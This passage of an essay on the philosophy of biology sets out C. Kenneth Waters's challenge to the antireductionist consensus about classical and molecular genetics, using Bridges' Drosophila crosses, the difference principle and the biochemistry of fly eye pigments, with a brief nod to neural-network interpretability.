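# Waters' rebuttal of the antireductionist consensus in genetics, and its lesson for interpretability

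## Classical genetics, molecular biology and the dispute over reduction

Classical genetics is the study of inheritance through breeding experiments. Thomas Hunt Morgan and his colleagues developed most of its theory between 1910 and about 1930, using the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, and their successors continued the work into the 1950s. These geneticists could predict which flies would have purple eyes and place the gene responsible on a particular chromosome, without knowing what a gene was made of or what it did inside the fly. Molecular biologists answered those questions in the decades after 1953, when James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA.

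The physics of molecules explained the behaviour of gases, and philosophers call this sort of explanation reduction. Many of them thought at first that molecular biology had explained classical genetics in the same way, but from the 1970s most philosophers of biology came to think that it had not. C. Kenneth Waters, a philosopher of science, replied in *Why the Anti-reductionist Consensus Won't Survive the Case of Classical Mendelian Genetics* (1990) that they had misread classical genetics. To follow the dispute, readers need some vocabulary from genetics and one definition that philosophers drew from physics.

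### The vocabulary of inheritance

Chromosomes are threadlike bodies inside cells. In most animals they come in matched pairs, one from each parent, and a fruit fly has four pairs. A classical gene is a unit on a chromosome that geneticists identify by the trait differences its variants cause, whatever it is made of. Its position on the chromosome is its locus. Because chromosomes are paired, a fly generally has two copies of each gene, and the two may differ. Geneticists call the different versions of a gene alleles.

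The main example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* is a gene on the fly's second chromosome with a normal allele, written +, and a mutant allele, written pr for "purple". A fly's genotype is the set of alleles it has, here +/+, +/pr or pr/pr. Its phenotype is its observable trait, here eye colour. Heterozygous flies, which have one allele of each kind, have ordinary red eyes, so red is dominant and purple is recessive. A purple-eyed fly must therefore have two copies of pr, but a red-eyed fly may carry one and pass it on.

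Meiosis is the cell division that produces gametes (eggs and sperm). Before the division, the chromosomes line up in pairs, and each gamete receives one member of every pair, so a +/pr fly normally puts + into half of its gametes and pr into the other half. Gregor Mendel inferred a rule of this kind from his pea plants in the nineteenth century, without knowing about chromosomes. Walter Sutton showed in 1903 that meiosis explains the rule (Sterelny and Griffiths, *Sex and Death*, 1999).

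Mendel's other rule held up less well. It says that genes at different loci pass to the gametes independently, so an organism with alleles A and a at one locus and B and b at another should produce the combinations AB, Ab, aB and ab equally often. This is generally true of genes on different chromosomes, but alleles close together on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together, which geneticists call linkage. Linkage is not complete, because paired chromosomes exchange segments before they separate. This exchange, called crossing over, can separate two alleles that began on one chromosome or join two that began on different members of the pair. It happens more often between loci that are farther apart. Morgan's group used this to map genes, reasoning that two genes separated in one gamete out of a hundred must lie closer together than two separated in ten out of a hundred. Their maps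 showed the order and approximate spacing of genes, even though nobody had seen the genes themselves.

### From DNA to protein

A DNA molecule consists of two strands wound round each other. Each strand is a chain of smaller molecules called nucleotides, which come in four kinds, A, T, G and C. An A in one strand always sits opposite a T in the other, and a G opposite a C. Waters (2019) gives the example of a stretch ATTGCAG, whose partner must be TAACGTC (*Presidential Address, PSA 2016*). Because each strand determines the sequence of the other, a cell can copy the molecule by separating the strands and building a new partner along each.

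Cells make proteins from DNA in two steps. In the first, transcription, the cell builds a single strand of a related molecule, RNA, along one strand of the DNA. The same pairing rules apply, except that RNA has U where DNA would have T, so ATTGCAG yields UAACGUC. In the second step, translation, the cell matches the RNA three nucleotides at a time to amino acids and links these into a chain called a polypeptide. The genetic code is the table that pairs triplets with amino acids. A protein consists of one or more polypeptides, and what it can do in the cell depends on the order of its amino acids. Some RNA molecules are never translated and have other functions.

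The usual slogan is that DNA makes RNA and RNA makes protein. Waters objects that this is false if taken literally, since both steps also need many other molecules. DNA matters most in determining sequence. Changing the order of nucleotides in a gene changes the order in the RNA, which may change the order of amino acids in the protein, which may in turn change something an observer can see.

The word "gene" has acquired two meanings. Morgan's students meant a unit on a chromosome that they detected through a difference between flies. A molecular biologist means, roughly, a stretch of DNA that serves as the template for some product. Much of the philosophical dispute is about how well these two meanings match.

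### Nagel's two conditions

Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), gave the definition of reduction that everyone in the dispute started from. To reduce a theory is to explain it by deducing its laws from the laws of another theory. He called this requirement derivability. Derivability entails a second requirement, connectability. If the laws to be deduced contain terms that the other theory lacks, extra premises, which philosophers call bridge principles, must link the two vocabularies.

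Thermodynamics was the model case. One of its laws concerns a gas at pressure $P$ in a volume $V$ at temperature $T$:

$$PV = \mu RT$$

Here $\mu$ is the amount of gas and $R$ is a constant. Treat the same gas as $N$ molecules flying about under Newton's laws, with an average kinetic energy $\bar{E}$ for each molecule, and a different equation follows:

$$PV = \tfrac{2}{3}N\bar{E}$$

Newton's mechanics does not contain the term "temperature", so we cannot deduce the first equation from the second alone. We also need the bridge principle $\bar{E} = \tfrac{3}{2}kT$, where $k$ is the constant $\mu R/N$. Substituting this into the second equation gives $PV = NkT$, which is $PV = \mu RT$. With the bridge principle, a law about heat therefore follows from facts about motion.

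The fit is less neat than this suggests, because physicists get the exact gas law only by making idealising assumptions about the molecules, as Philip Kitcher (1984) points out in *1953 and all That. A Tale of Two Sciences*. Philosophers also disagreed about how strong a bridge principle has to be. Many took it to state an identity, such as that temperature is mean kinetic energy, whereas Nagel himself did not even require the link to run in both directions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008). This matters for genetics because an identity between classical genes and pieces of DNA is far harder to establish than a one-way conditional.

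The debate was about whether what molecular biologists know explains what classical geneticists knew. No major participant doubted that organisms consist of molecules.

### How denial became the common view

Kenneth Schaffner took up Nagel's model for biology in the late 1960s, when biologists had just worked out the genetic code and hopes of tying biology to chemistry were high. He saw that the model needed repair, because an older theory usually contains some false statements, and these cannot be deduced from true ones. Mendel's rules were an obvious example. Linkage breaks the rule of independence, and even the rule of equal shares has exceptions. Kitcher cites the t-allele, a gene in the house mouse that heterozygous males pass to 95 per cent of their sperm. Schaffner therefore proposed that the newer theory need only entail a corrected version of the older one that is strongly analogous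 to the original. In *The Watson-Crick model and reductionism*, Schaffner (1969) claimed that molecular genetics was in the process of reducing classical genetics in this sense. He thought the derivation was possible in principle and would come, though he did not claim that anyone had written it out.

David Hull replied to Schaffner in *Reduction in Genetics* (1972). He observed that philosophers and biologists commonly believed in the reduction, and he set out empirical and conceptual difficulties for any systematic inference from one theory to the other. In his book *Philosophy of Biological Science* (1974), he concentrated on connectability, arguing that the basic terms of classical genetics have no suitable counterparts in the language of DNA. Hull and Michael Ruse also asked how much the old theory could be corrected before it was deduced without being replaced by a different theory.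 Schaffner required the corrected theory to be "strongly analogous" to the original, but that phrase doesn't specify how much correction is allowed.

Histories of the debate tend to say that Hull denied that genetics was reduced, but he himself objected to this. In a second paper with the same main title, Hull (1979) replied to a critic, William Goosens, that he had never argued against the reduction of Mendelian genetics to molecular biology. He thought genetics was "a paradigm case" of reduction in the ordinary, untheorised sense of the word. He was criticising Nagel and Schaffner's analysis of reduction, and he had picked Schaffner's version because he considered it the best of its kind. So one could conclude from Hull's arguments either that molecular biology had not reduced classical genetics, or that it had and philosophers had a poor account of reduction.

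Most of those who came after him drew the first conclusion. William Wimsatt, Lindley Darden and Nancy Maull did so in the 1970s, and John Dupré and Richard Burian in the 1990s. By 1984 Kitcher could write that reduction "used to be a popular philosophical answer". He made one of the two most influential arguments against it, that the behaviour of chromosomes explains inheritance better than molecular detail could. Alexander Rosenberg made the other in *The Structure of Biological Science* (1985), where he argued that the relations between genes and traits are too complex for anyone to connect the two gene concepts. Waters later named the shared view the antireductionist consensus.

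The antireductionists agreed that classical genetics was not being reduced to molecular biology, but they had different reasons. Kitcher believed that the chromosome-level explanation was objectively the best one. Rosenberg thought that molecular biology would explain inheritance better in principle, and that only the limits of human minds prevented it from doing so. He later changed his position, partly because computers had extended those limits. In *Reduction*, Hüttemann and Love trace the consensus to other objections, all to Schaffner's model: that molecular genetics was replacing the older theory, that genetic knowledge does not take the form of a small set of universal laws, and that a derivation possible only "in principle" does little to explain why molecular biology succeeded. Schaffner conceded in 1974 that carrying out the reduction was peripheral to molecular biologists' work.

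The antireductionist consensus lacked an account of how classical genetics and molecular biology are related, if not by reduction. Kitcher complained of this in 1984 and tried to supply one. Rosenberg (1997), in *Reductionism Redux*, still noted that the consensus included no positive account of the relationship. This is a real gap, since hardly anyone disputed that molecular biology had done something important for genetics.

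### What philosophers of psychology took from the case

The argument spread beyond philosophy of biology, perhaps because other philosophers needed an example. Psychologists explain behaviour by beliefs, desires and memories, while neuroscientists explain it by nerve cells, and philosophers wanted to know what would happen to psychology if neuroscience never reduced it. Genetics looked like a case where the question of reduction had already been settled.

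Functionalists define a mental state by what it does and leave open what it consists of. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor had concluded from this that psychology was independent of the sciences below it. In *Functionalism and Reductionism* (1979), Robert Richardson drew an extended parallel with Mendelian and molecular genetics to argue that functional definitions do not rule out a reduction of the classic kind. Patricia Kitcher disputed this in 1980. In *Genetics, reduction and functional psychology* (1982), she accepted that the reduction of genetics had failed, and reasoned that psychology would keep the same autonomy from lower-level sciences as classical genetics had.

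Patricia Churchland also accepted that classical genetics had failed to reduce to molecular biology, but she drew nearly the opposite lesson. In *Neurophilosophy* (1986) she expected neuroscience to eliminate present-day psychological theory, much as the central causal notion of classical genetics had supposedly been eliminated. *What Price Neurophilosophy?* replies to her and Paul Churchland that the failure of classical genetics to reduce did not suggest that anyone should eliminate it, so a similar failure in psychology would not by itself count against beliefs and desires. The later history of genetics favours this reply, since geneticists still reason about crosses and traits in the classical way, within what is now a single, thoroughly molecular science. But that history is also awkward for Patricia Kitcher, because a method used within molecular genetics is hardly autonomous from it.

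Waters opened his 1990 paper with Churchland and Kitcher, who disagreed about psychology but agreed about genetics. He thought they were both wrong about genetics.

### Waters and his papers

Waters took his doctorate in history and philosophy of science at Indiana University in 1985, and held a visiting post in biochemistry and cell biology at Rice University in the autumn of 1989, shortly before his paper appeared. Against the antireductionist consensus, he argued that classical geneticists explained differences between organisms by differences in genes, and that molecular biology explains how such differences arise. He later changed his view of reduction, concluding that both reductionists and antireductionists had focused too much on theories and explanations, and that genetics transformed biology through its power as a means of investigation.

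Waters's *Curriculum Vitae* shows how long the change took. "Genes Made Molecular" appeared in 1994 and "Molecules Made Biological" in 2000. In "What was Classical Genetics?" (2004), he argued that patterns of investigation, more than a theory, structured the knowledge of Morgan's school. "Causes that Make a Difference" (2007) analyzes what sets DNA apart from the many other causes at work in a cell. The title of Waters (2008), *Beyond Theoretical Reduction and Layer-Cake Antireduction*, makes his break with both of the old camps plain. The "layer cake" is the picture of biology as a stack of sciences that each explain their own level. He gave the fullest statement of his later view in his 2016 presidential address to the Philosophy of Science Association, published in October 2019.

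The same list of publications includes the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on molecular genetics, which Waters published in 2007. The current version still sets out his criticisms of the consensus at length, so readers who learn of the dispute there get largely one party's account. The encyclopedia's article on reductionism in biology describes a "skeptical consensus" about theory reduction and cites Waters as the exception.

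People who study artificial neural networks face a similar question. When they find that changing a pattern of internal activity, which they call a feature, alters a network's behaviour, they must decide how much of that behaviour they have explained.

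## How classical geneticists explained inheritance: gene differences and trait differences

Waters's argument depends on a claim about what kind of explanation Morgan's group gave, which he illustrates in his 1994 paper with two crosses by Calvin Bridges, one of Morgan's students. Bridges discovered the purple-eyed mutant in February 1912, according to Lindsley and Grell (1972), in *Purple [pr]*, an entry in a catalogue of fly mutants. Bridges and Morgan later surveyed the mutants of the second chromosome in a volume they shared with Alfred Sturtevant, *Contributions to the genetics of Drosophila melanogaster* (1919).

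The crosses follow two genes on that chromosome. One is the gene with the alleles + and pr. The other has a recessive mutant allele, vg (for "vestigial"). Flies with two copies of vg have stumps for wings.

### The first cross

Bridges mated flies that had purple eyes and vestigial wings with flies from a normal stock. All the offspring had red eyes and normal wings.

A geneticist explains this by first tracing the genes. Purple and vestigial are recessive, so the mutant parents must have had pr and vg on both copies of the second chromosome. Earlier breeding had shown that the normal stock had neither. Each offspring received one copy of the chromosome from each parent, which gave it the genotype pr vg/+ +, where the slash separates the two copies.

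The geneticist infers the traits only after this step. One normal allele of each gene is enough for red eyes and normal wings, so every fly in this generation should look normal, and they all did.

### The testcross

Bridges then mated daughters from the first cross with males that had purple eyes and vestigial wings. Geneticists call this a testcross. The males can pass on only pr and vg, and because both are recessive, they hide nothing that comes from the mother. A red-eyed offspring must have received + from her, and a purple-eyed one must have received pr. Counting the flies is therefore a way of counting her eggs. (Bridges had to use daughters for this, since crossing over does not occur in male *Drosophila*.)

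The middle column below gives his results. The last column gives counts for a cross in which the mothers instead had pr on one chromosome and vg on the other. Both sets appear in a course table from North Dakota State University.

| Alleles in the egg | Offspring | Mothers pr vg/+ + | Mothers pr +/+ vg |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + | red eyes, normal wings | 1,339 | 157 |
| pr vg | purple eyes, vestigial wings | 1,195 | 146 |
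| + vg | red eyes, vestigial wings | 151 | 965 |
| pr + | purple eyes, normal wings | 154 | 1,067 |

If the two genes passed to the eggs independently, each class in Bridges' cross would contain about 710 flies, as a genetics textbook from Macmillan points out. The actual numbers are nowhere near that. Most of the eggs received one of the mother's two chromosomes with its original pair of alleles. In the rest, crossing over between the two loci had joined the normal allele of one gene to the mutant allele of the other. The share of these recombinant flies is

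$$\frac{151 + 154}{1339 + 1195 + 151 + 154} = \frac{305}{2839} \approx 10.7\%.$$

The alleles tend to stay in the arrangement they started in, whichever that was. In the last column, where pr and vg start on different chromosomes, flies with both mutant traits are the rarest class. This rules out the explanation that purple eyes and stunted wings simply go together, perhaps because one process in the growing fly affects both. The recombinants in this cross are the 157 and the 146, which make up 303 of 2,335 flies, or 13.0 per cent. That is a little higher than in Bridges' cross, and the gap is probably more than sampling error, but rates of crossing over vary with conditions such as temperature and the mother's age.

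The two-stage explanation accounts for all of this. The geneticist first works out which alleles the eggs contain, now allowing for crossing over, and then infers the eye and wing traits from those alleles. Nearly all of the explanation is in the first stage, and the second reuses the two facts about dominance used for the first cross.

Meiosis should produce the two common classes in equal numbers, but there are 144 more normal flies than doubly mutant ones. Probably fewer of the double mutants survived to be counted, which would mean the alleles affected more than eyes and wings.

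### What the explanation leaves out

The geneticist can reason this way without knowing what a gene consists of, what it does in a cell, or how a fly grows an eye. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about the simpler cross with purple alone, and it also holds for the testcross. The reasoning requires that copies of genes pass from parents to offspring in a known pattern, and that the difference between pr and +, whatever it is, causes the difference between purple and red. Many biologists before the 1940s expected genes to turn out to be proteins. If they had been right, Bridges' counts and his explanation of them would not have changed.

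In *The Physical Basis of Heredity* (1919), Morgan insisted that breeding results alone establish that there are genes, "quite independently of any further attributes or localizations", though he also described the gene as a small piece of material in the chromosome. In his Nobel lecture, quoted in an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, he observed that geneticists had not agreed on whether genes were real or fictitious, and that this did not make "the slightest difference" for breeding experiments.

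This is how geneticists could build a successful science of heredity while knowing almost nothing about development. To say that they explained eye colour overstates what they did, because they explained why some flies in a bottle had purple eyes while their sisters had red ones, but not how flies develop coloured eyes at all.

### The difference principle

Waters (1994) calls the assumption behind the second stage, that gene differences cause phenotypic differences, a "classical dogma". The name "difference principle" comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on molecular genetics, which states the assumption more carefully as the claim that differences in a classical gene cause uniform trait differences in particular genetic and environmental contexts.

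"Uniform" means that the same gene difference goes with the same trait difference in all the flies compared. The claim would be false without the reference to contexts, because a gene's effect can depend on the organism's other genes, called its genetic background. Lindsley and Grell report that the purple mutation, pr, gives orange eyes in flies that also have the mutation scarlet, and reddish brown eyes in flies that also have the mutation brown. A geneticist who replaces + with pr without keeping the background constant therefore cannot predict the eye colour.

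The environment matters in the same way. Wilhelm Johannsen grew separate lines of beans, each descended by self-fertilization from a single bean. The original beans had two identical alleles of every gene involved, probably because their ancestors had self-fertilized for many generations, so all the plants in a line had the same genes. Beans within a line still differed in weight, but heavy and light beans had offspring with the same spread of weights. The weight differences within a line came from growing conditions, and the plants did not pass them on.

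An earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the classical view as being that genotype together with environment produces phenotype. We can write this as a function, separating the gene under study from the rest of the genotype:

$$P = f(g, b, e)$$

Here $P$ is the trait, $g$ the alleles at the locus of interest, $b$ the genetic background and $e$ the environment. A difference claim compares two values of $g$ while $b$ and $e$ stay fixed:

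$$f(g_1, b, e) \neq f(g_0, b, e)$$

For purple, $g_0$ is +/+, $g_1$ is pr/pr, $b$ is the rest of the genes in Bridges' stock, and $e$ is a culture bottle in Morgan's laboratory. The left side is purple and the right side is red. A geneticist can establish this without knowing anything else about $f$.

A contribution claim mentions $g$ alone. "The gene for red eyes" is one, if taken literally, since it credits one gene with the redness as such. For a claim like that to have a definite meaning, one would need some way of dividing the trait among its causes. With a measurable trait the simplest way would be a sum:

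$$f(g, b, e) = u(g) + v(b, e)$$

Then $u(g)$ would be the gene's own share. But many traits do not divide like this. Morgan describes two strains of maize that both have white kernels but produce coloured kernels when crossed. Colour requires two factors, and each strain has only one. Adding the first factor turns a white kernel coloured if the second is present, and does nothing if it is absent, so there is no such quantity as the first factor's share of the colour. The difference claims are still definite, as long as they include the background.

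Even where the sum holds, comparing flies with different alleles gives only $u(g_1) - u(g_0)$. Adding any constant to $u$ and subtracting it from $v$ changes no predictions, so a breeder who knew every difference the gene could make would still not know how much of the trait the gene contributes.

### Did geneticists mean this?

The distinction is Waters's, and it defends classical genetics only if Morgan's group did not believe in genes "for" traits. Their writings mostly support his reading.

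White-eyed flies are less fertile than wild ones and survive less well, and Morgan noted in 1919 that these weaknesses reappear whenever a cross produces white-eyed flies. One gene difference has several effects, and geneticists follow whichever is easiest to see. He concluded that the difference in the hereditary material is "more significant than the character chosen as its index". An index only shows which allele a fly has, so his conclusion would be odd if a gene were defined by a trait it produces. The shortage of doubly mutant flies in Bridges' testcross may well reflect other effects of the mutant alleles, beyond the traits used to identify them.

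Many genes can also affect a single trait. By 1915 Morgan's group had found mutations at 25 loci that affected eye colour, and Waters cites this number against the idea that they assumed one gene for each trait. Four years later Morgan put the number at about 50, with another 15 for body colour and at least 10 for wing length. He added that purple eyes are practically indistinguishable from those of two other mutants, maroon and garnet. A geneticist therefore cannot tell from the colour alone which gene has changed. The group had also explained in 1915 that when they called a factor the cause of pink eyes, they meant only that pink-eyed flies differ from normal ones in that factor and no other. Sturtevant made the same point about white eyes in his doctoral thesis.

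Morgan did sometimes write about what genes produce. He suggested that every gene might affect many parts of the body, and that all the hereditary material might contribute to each part. But he presented these claims as inferences from differences. Mutations at about 50 loci change the colour of the eye, so the normal alleles at those loci probably help to make the normal colour. This conclusion about production was vague, and he did not try to say what each gene supplied.

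Geneticists' less careful language is harder for Waters to explain. In *An Introduction to Genetics* (1939), Sturtevant and George Beadle wrote of "the bar gene" and its effect on the eye. Bar-eyed flies have narrow eyes with fewer facets than normal, and the phrase sounds like a name for something that makes eyes narrow. Waters reads it as shorthand for the comparative claim that, in a given context, flies with the Bar allele have fewer facets than flies with the normal allele because of this difference in alleles.

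The biology of Bar favours this reading. The CGSLab catalogue attributes the mutation to a repeated chromosome region, and the arrangement of the repeats matters as well as their number. Sturtevant found in 1925 that flies with two Bar units on the same chromosome have fewer eye facets than flies with one unit on each, though both have two units in total. So he could hardly have thought of Bar as an ingredient that removes a fixed number of facets. Nor is Bar a different version of an ordinary gene. The comparison between Bar and normal chromosomes still explains the narrow eyes, as one would expect if geneticists had never relied on a view of what the difference was.

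Tudor Baetu, a later philosopher, also says that classical geneticists defined genes as "difference makers". His support is not fully independent because he cites Waters, but he also cites Morgan and several historians.

### Hull and Kitcher on the classical gene

Waters argues that David Hull and Philip Kitcher both got the classical gene concept wrong by tying a gene to the trait it helps produce and overlooking the difference its variants make. Kitcher's version of the concept is more precise, which makes Waters' objection easier to understand.

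Kitcher (1982), in *Genes*, starts from a trait such as eye colour and defines its "gene complex" as all the chromosomal material whose nature determines which form the trait takes. He then divides this complex into segments as coarsely as possible while still allowing for at least as many genotypes as there are phenotypes in the breeding data. A gene is a segment in the division that would be best given ideal data.

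The problem with this definition is that it requires us to collect everything responsible for eye colour before dividing it into genes. Bridges never did this and did not need to, because he could place purple on the second chromosome before most of the other genes that affect eye colour had been discovered. If Morgan was right that all the hereditary material may be involved in every part of the body, the gene complex for eye colour might be the entire set of chromosomes, and so might the complex for wings.

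Waters is somewhat hard on Kitcher. The same paper also defines a mutation site as a region where a change to the normal complex produces a specific deviation from the normal phenotype, and Kitcher requires every gene to contain at least one such site. This is effectively a claim about differences. He also says that eye colour depends on many genes on different chromosomes, so he knew how geneticists found genes. But Waters has a point, because Kitcher treats the procedure as a way of making precise the idea that a gene has a "distinctive role in the production of a phenotypic trait", and the procedure works whether or not anyone has an idea about production.

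The mistake matters for reduction because it changes what people look for in the DNA. Someone who thinks the classical gene produces a trait will look for a piece of DNA that does so, and will find that many pieces are involved. Thinking of the gene in terms of differences leads to a far more modest search for whatever differs between the DNA of purple-eyed and red-eyed flies, which molecular geneticists have since carried out.

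### Inheritance outside the principle

The reading fits the analysis of crosses very well, but it fits classical genetics less well if the term covers everything Morgan's group and their successors studied up to the 1950s.

Some inheritance does not involve differences in classical genes. Carl Correns worked on a variety of the four-o'clock plant with green branches, white branches and branches that are a patchwork of both. Seeds from a green branch grow into green plants and seeds from a white branch grow into white plants, wherever the pollen comes from. Morgan explained this by the bodies in plant cells that contain the green pigment. They multiply on their own outside the nucleus, and in this plant they reach the next generation only through the egg. In snapdragons, by contrast, a cross between green and white gives green offspring whichever parent is the mother, and the next generation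 has three green plants to one white, as expected for a gene on a chromosome.

Morgan included such cases in his account of heredity and did not treat them as a crisis. Correns reasoned in the same way as before, explaining a difference between plants by a difference in something they had inherited. But that something was not a gene on a chromosome, so the difference principle as stated does not cover it.

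In silkworms, the colour of a membrane around the embryo depends on the mother's genes, whatever the embryo's own genes are, so the usual Mendelian ratios appear one generation late. To fit this case to $P = f(g, b, e)$, one has to count the mother's genotype as part of the embryo's environment or let $g$ refer to a different animal from $P$. Neither adjustment is a serious problem for Waters, but the case shows that the traits of the organism carrying a gene are sometimes the wrong place to look for that gene's effect.

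### From gene differences to what genes do

The more important exception is the work of geneticists who wanted to know what genes do. The historian Raphael Falk, whose view the essay in The Philosophers' Magazine summarises, thinks the classical gene always had two identities. It was a tool for predicting and analysing crosses, which is the identity Waters's principle describes, and also a hypothetical material thing that some geneticists tried to learn more about.

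In the 1930s Beadle and Boris Ephrussi removed eye-forming tissue from fly larvae and implanted it in other larvae. Lindsley and Grell record that tissue from a larva with the purple mutation still developed its own colour inside a host with normal genes. Nothing circulating in the host's body could make up for the mutation, so the gene presumably acts within the eye tissue. With a few other mutants, the host did supply what was missing, and the implanted eye came out normal. This suggested that those genes were needed to make some substance that travels through the body.

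Beadle then looked for an organism whose chemistry would be easier to study, and chose the bread mould *Neurospora*. Ordinary strains can live on a very simple medium because they make almost all the vitamins and amino acids they need. In 1941 he and Edward Tatum exposed the mould to radiation, grew the descendants on a rich medium, and then moved samples to the simple one. Of about 2,000 strains, three grew normally on the rich medium but hardly at all on the simple one. Beadle and Tatum added nutrients one at a time to find what each strain could no longer make. One needed vitamin B6, another vitamin B1, and the third para-aminobenzoic acid. When they crossed the B6 strain with a normal one, the offspring inherited the defect in the pattern expected from a difference in a single gene.

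All the evidence here consists of difference claims. The mutant and the normal strain grow differently on the same medium. When Beadle and Tatum varied $e$ as well as $g$ by adding the right vitamin to the medium, the difference in growth disappeared. They inferred that the normal gene is needed for a step in making the vitamin. Cells carry out such steps with enzymes, proteins that speed up particular reactions, so Beadle and Tatum proposed that genes control reactions by determining which enzymes the cell has. Biologists soon shortened this to "one gene, one enzyme".

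The claim that genes specify enzymes is about what a gene contributes, and geneticists made it well before anyone knew the structure of DNA. This counts against the view that classical geneticists spoke only of differences. It counts much less against Waters' argument, which requires that explanations of inheritance patterns never relied on such claims. Bridges' explanation of his 2,839 flies, for example, did not depend on whether genes specify enzymes.

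Beadle and Tatum's claim also differs from talk of a gene for red eyes because it links a gene to an enzyme, which is close to the gene in the chain of causes. It leaves open how many other enzymes a vitamin or an eye colour requires. Later biologists still had to amend the slogan "one gene, one enzyme", because some enzymes consist of several different polypeptides, each with its own gene, and some genes specify RNA that the cell never translates into protein.

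## The objection that classical and molecular genes cannot be connected

By the 1980s biologists could trace much of the route from a fly's DNA to its eye colour, and Rosenberg based his 1985 argument against reduction on how complicated that route was. The idea that the classical and molecular gene concepts don't match goes back to Hull, but Waters considers Rosenberg's version the most rigorous and directs most of his reply at it.

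### Rosenberg's argument

Rosenberg's example is the ordinary red eye of *Drosophila*. The fly makes its eye pigment through branching chemical pathways that start from many separate genes. Some of these genes are redundant, so the fly makes the pigment even when they fail. Some work only in combination, and some belong to several pathways that lead to different traits. Rosenberg later reported an estimate by the biologist Walter Gehring that about 2,500 of the fly's roughly 17,000 genes take part in forming its eye.

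His argument runs as follows:

1. Classical geneticists identify a gene by its effect on a trait, such as eye colour.
2. Each molecular gene can affect many traits, and many molecular genes affect each trait. Philosophers call this a many-many relation.
3. To say in molecular terms what a classical gene is, one would therefore have to describe all the DNA behind the trait, or the whole network of reactions that leads from the DNA to the trait.
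4. Such a description would be too intricate to explain anything in practice.
5. So there is no usable link between the two gene concepts, and molecular biology cannot systematically explain classical genetics.

Rosenberg claims that a molecular description of "the gene for red eyes" would not be "usable", in the sense that nobody could explain much with it. He does not claim that such a description is impossible. He can therefore accept that biologists explain single cases in molecular terms, as they did with sickle-cell anaemia. Further discoveries about eye colour would not weaken his claim either, because they would only make the description longer.

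### Waters' reply

Waters accepts that the relation between molecular genes and traits is many-many, but he argues that classical geneticists already knew this. Sturtevant described the same complexity in his 1916 doctoral thesis, before anyone knew what genes were made of, using the same example. He wrote that a difference in a single gene separates red-eyed flies from white-eyed ones, but that the red colour needs at least five genes acting together, and probably very many more, with some on every chromosome. He added that many other genes affect the colour indirectly, including any that the fly needs to stay alive. Sturtevant concluded that we can "in no sense identify a given gene with the red color". He quoted the biologist E. B. Wilson, who thought that the entire hereditary material helps produce every character, directly or indirectly.

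Morgan's group mapped dozens of genes that had a many-many relation to traits. This is a problem for Rosenberg, because if such a relation made genes impossible to pick out, the group could not have picked out any.

They could do so because they were tracking differences between flies, not looking for whatever makes an eye red. Waters holds that the normal allele of the *white* gene, on the X chromosome, explains only why the red-eyed flies in a given population have red eyes instead of white ones. So Rosenberg is wrong to infer that, because geneticists identify the gene by a trait, a molecular account of the gene must cover whatever produces the trait.

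Waters attributes the simple relations geneticists found, despite the complexity of the underlying ones, to the flies they used. A laboratory stock consisted of close relatives with very similar genetic backgrounds, so a change in one gene had the same effect in nearly all of them. In molecular terms, this similarity means that the flies had the same DNA wherever it mattered to the trait, which gave their cells the same potential to respond to the change.

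That answers the argument as Rosenberg stated it, but Waters also needs to show that the many-to-many relation between molecular genes and traits explains the one between classical genes and traits. Both relations could exist without one explaining the other. Waters says that the chemistry of the cell does explain the classical relation, but he does not work through a case. Sturtevant's example is the obvious one to try.

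### How a fly comes to have white eyes

A normal fly's eye is brownish red because it contains red pigments called pteridines and brown ones called ommochromes. The fly makes the two classes of pigment along separate pathways and stores them in tiny granules inside the cells of the eye. The raw materials have to cross a membrane to get into the granules. The gene *white* codes for the White protein, which is half of a transporter that carries them across, as Ferreiro, Pérez and colleagues (2018) explain in *Drosophila melanogaster White Mutant w1118 Undergo Retinal Degeneration*. With the Brown protein as its other half, the transporter carries guanine, a raw material for the red pigments. With the Scarlet protein, it carries tryptophan and kynurenine, raw materials for the brown ones. The fly database FlyBase (2026) lists the pairing of Scarlet with White as probable in its entry for the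 *scarlet* gene.

The eye colours of the mutants follow from this.

| Gene that has failed | Transporters left | Pigments in the eye | Eye colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | both | red and brown | brownish red |
| *brown* | White–Scarlet | brown | brown |
| *scarlet* | White–Brown | red | bright red |
| *white* | neither | none | white |
| *brown* and *scarlet* | neither | none | white |

We can write $W$, $B$ and $S$ for the three genes, with the value 1 if the fly has a working copy and 0 if it does not. Then, with 1 for a pigment that is present and 0 for one that is absent,

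$$\text{red} = W \times B, \qquad \text{brown} = W \times S.$$

A fly has white eyes when both products are 0, which happens if $W$ is 0 or if $B$ and $S$ are both 0. Even this small example has the many-many relation, since one gene affects two pigments, each pigment depends on two genes, and different failures can produce the same white eye.

The names of the fly genes *brown* and *scarlet* are misleading as descriptions of what the genes contribute. The fly needs *brown* to make the red pigment in its eyes and *scarlet* to make the brown pigment. Geneticists named each gene after the eye color of flies in which it had failed, which makes sense if they identify a gene by the difference that a change in it makes.

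Breeders can discover part of this without any chemistry. In *Drosophila eye color trait lab*, an Indiana University teaching exercise by Bonner and Hengeveld, students cross white-eyed flies with normal ones, and all the offspring have red eyes. When students cross these offspring with the white-eyed stock, they get red, brown, scarlet and white eyes in roughly equal numbers. A single gene would have given only two kinds of flies, so at least two genes must be involved, and the white-eyed flies must be the ones that lack working copies of both *brown* and *scarlet*. Crossing the red-eyed offspring with each other should give one white-eyed fly in sixteen, but students often get fewer, and sometimes none, because larvae with both defects compete badly for food in a crowded bottle. The transporters explain why flies with both defects have white eyes.

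The products also show that the effect of $W$ depends on the genetic background. If $B$ and $S$ are both 1, changing $W$ from 1 to 0 turns a brownish-red eye white. If $B$ and $S$ are both 0, the same change does nothing, because the eye is already white. Morgan's ordinary stocks had a uniform background in which nearly every fly had working copies of *brown* and *scarlet*, so the colour depended on *white* alone. A geneticist did not have to know that those two genes existed, as long as they did not vary.

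Morgan's group had found the opposite case by 1915. They could not tell flies with the vermilion mutation from flies with the pink one if both also had the mutation for white eyes, but crosses with other flies would make the difference visible again. The chemistry explains why the white-eye mutation hides vermilion. *An Eye on Trafficking Genes* (Grant, Maga and colleagues, 2016) explains that flies with the vermilion mutation lack an enzyme they need to make any brown pigment. In a fly without the White protein, having the enzyme makes no visible difference, because the granules stay empty either way.

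### One gene, many traits

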